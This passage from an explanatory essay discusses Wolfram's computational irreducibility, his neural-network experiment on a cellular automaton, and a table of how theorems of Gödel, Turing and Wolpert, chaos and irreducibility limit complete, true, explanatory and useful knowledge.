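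Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, thinks many ordinary systems are unpredictable in a milder sense, which he calls computational irreducibility. An astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet will be in a thousand years without working out its position on each day in between. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many other systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate every step. He concludes that AI will never completely "solve science", although he thinks every irreducible system has infinitely many aspects that can be predicted with less work.

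In one experiment, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. The network predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but got the details of the complicated parts wrong. This one small network didn't find a shortcut, but one may still exist.

Wolfram's general argument rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. The principle is a hypothesis, whereas the results of Gödel, Turing and Wolpert are theorems. Mathematicians have proved that some computations can't be sped up very much, but those proofs don't show whether a particular storm or living cell carries out such a computation.

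### Which demands fail

For each limit, the table shows which of the four demands on perfect understanding (completeness, truth, explanation and use) it prevents a reader from meeting, and whether it would still apply to an agent with every possible instrument.

| Limit | Demand it defeats | Would it remain for the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Two explanations that predict the same text | Explanation | Not if an experiment can tell them apart |
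| Fitch's proof | Completeness, if any truth is unknown | Yes |
| Grim's argument | Completeness, if the argument works | Yes |
| Gödel's theorems | Completeness, for anyone who relies on a fixed set of axioms | Yes |
| Turing's theorem | Completeness, for anyone who relies on an algorithm | Yes |
| Wolpert's theorem | Completeness, or truth if the knower has to answer | Yes |
| Chaos | Completeness about the future, and use | Yes, but new measurements can correct each forecast |
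| Irreducibility | Use, when the answer comes too late, and perhaps explanation | Yes, if Wolfram is right |

Most of these limits prevent a reader from knowing everything, but none forces it to believe anything false as long as it can decline to answer. Most also still allow explanation, since someone can know why salt melts ice without knowing which programs eventually stop. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) argues that complete knowledge would be useless for understanding, because understanding requires separating what is essential from what is not. But complete knowledge wouldn't prevent understanding, since a complete knower would also know which facts were essential.

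The agent's instruments would fill some gaps that are not in the table, such as facts that nobody has recorded, if some trace of them survives. Chaos would still prevent the agent from forecasting the weather a year ahead, but the agent could measure the temperature every morning and start a new forecast. The reader would have to wait for somebody else to publish the measurements.
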